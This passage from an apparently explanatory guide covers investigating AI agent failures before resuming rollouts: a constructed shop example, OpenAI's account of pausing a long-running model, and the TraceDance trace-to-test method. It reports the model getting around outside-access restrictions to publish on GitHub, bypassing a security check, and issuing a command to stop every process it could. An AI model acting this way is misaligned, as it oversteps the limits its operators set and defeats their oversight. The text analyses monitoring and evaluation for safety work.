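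Engineers should therefore compare re-runs with the original records as well as with each other. At the constructed shop, the production configuration in the production-like environment had to produce about five retries, as it had in the canary stage. If it had produced two, the copied environment would have been missing something important, and the other three results would have been hard to interpret.

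### How OpenAI paused and restored a long-running model

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model, which could work alone for very long periods, had disproved a mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

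In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only on the company's internal chat service. The task came from a public contest whose instructions asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to publish its method there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check while openly telling the user what it was doing.

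OpenAI's evaluations had not captured this behaviour. Many safety controls also judge one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can still lead to something that nobody would have approved. The company paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, after finding that its models were worse at this.
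- It added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it. The user can then inspect the run and let it continue if the alarm was false.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a "small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

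This evidence makes a limited return reasonable, but it does not show which change helped most, because OpenAI altered the model, the monitoring and the users' controls and published no results for each change alone. The post also omits the number of replays and the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not repeat the same actions in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the model behaves well in a replay, that replay does not test whether the monitor would have caught it misbehaving. Since every replay came from a known failure, success in the replays is weak evidence about failures not yet seen.

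The account also comes from the developer, which judged the severity itself. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The report of no serious circumvention is hard to interpret without the number of runs. If there were only 100 runs, all without serious circumvention, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

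### Turning failures into tests

A company with only a few incidents can write tests from them by hand. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the work. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in ordinary language. Software searches production traces for visible signs of it, such as errors or repeated calls, and an inexpensive model confirms the matches. The system then cuts each trace just before the agent's bad decision and gives the earlier part to the model under test. Three judge models score that model's next turn from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 is a pass. The system doesn't carry out the actions in that turn, so developers don't need to rebuild the environment or simulate tool responses.

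The researchers used 252,557 sessions from two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Their system met 102 of 107 requests for tests (95.3%) and produced 107 sets with 4,125 cases. Two people independently checked 100 of the cases, and both confirmed the unwanted behaviour in 84. Nine leading models passed an average of 26.7% of cases. They averaged 25.0% on the set covering agents that repeat a failing call without changing anything.

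On average, only 38.1% of failed responses repeated the bad behaviour, while 57.0% avoided it but handled the situation poorly in some other way. By a rough calculation, the models repeated the behaviour in about 28% of all cases. The grading is also uncertain. The judges agreed with people on 81.0% of verdicts, but people failed so many responses that a judge who failed everything would have agreed slightly more often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the judges and people was 0.40, and agreement between two people was 0.31. A single verdict is therefore much less reliable than an average over many cases.

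The constructed shop could cut off its traces just after the payment service rejects a call, then check whether the agent waits or retries at once. This would test the agent's decision, but the shop would still need a staging environment with the request limit to check how many retries the whole run contains and whether the customer gets the right amount. The pass rate also can't show how often the problem will occur in production, because every case comes from a situation in which an agent has already failed.

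### Criteria for resuming

Four conditions should hold before a rollout resumes:

1. Re-runs support the suspected cause. Adding the factor produces the failure and removing it stops the failure, over enough runs to rule out chance.
2. A test now reproduces the failure with the unrepaired agent. A test that the old agent also passes can't show that the repair worked.
3. The repaired agent passes that test and still passes the earlier ones.
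4. The new version returns to the smallest canary stage, with all its limits in force.

The constructed shop's engineers add the request limit to the staging payment service, and the unrepaired agent again makes an average of five retries per disputed refund. They then change the payment tool so that one request returns all earlier refunds on an order, and a rejection includes the time to wait. The average falls to one retry. They confirm this in the payment service's log, because the agent's trace would not show retries made by the tool itself. They also test the repair on disputed refunds they had not used to design it.

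If the shop finds the cause in the environment, it does not have to change its agent. It could accept the four extra requests and correct its staging environment and forecast instead. The second and third conditions would then apply to the forecast, which would have to match production.

At 1% of traffic, the repaired agent would handle 200 runs a day, about half of them disputed. The shop would have the 104 disputed runs it needs in a little over a day. It should not count runs from the first canary stage towards this total, because they came from a different version of the agent.

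### When no cause turns up

The address-lookup site is harder to explain. Suppose the traces show that the model itself requested the site, but nothing distinguishes those three runs from hundreds of others. The engineers replay each of the three runs 20 times, and the agent never contacts the site. By the rule of three, the rate in those situations could still be as high as 5% after 60 replays without a contact.

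The shop can still resume if it can prevent the harm whatever the cause. It can block every destination outside the approved list and set an alarm to go off at each blocked attempt. If the agent still tries to reach the site in 0.3% of runs, there is about a 95% chance of at least one attempt in the next 1,000 runs. At 1% of traffic, those runs would take five days. Each attempt would give the engineers another trace to study, without sending anyone's address to an outsider.

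Some failures are impossible to contain this way. If the agent had used a manager's account for reasons nobody could find, replacing the password would protect only that account. The shop should then keep the old version and improve its recording. It can also undo every change since the last good version, then reintroduce them one at a time, each with its own canary stage. This is slow, but it may identify the change responsible even if nobody understands how it causes the failure.
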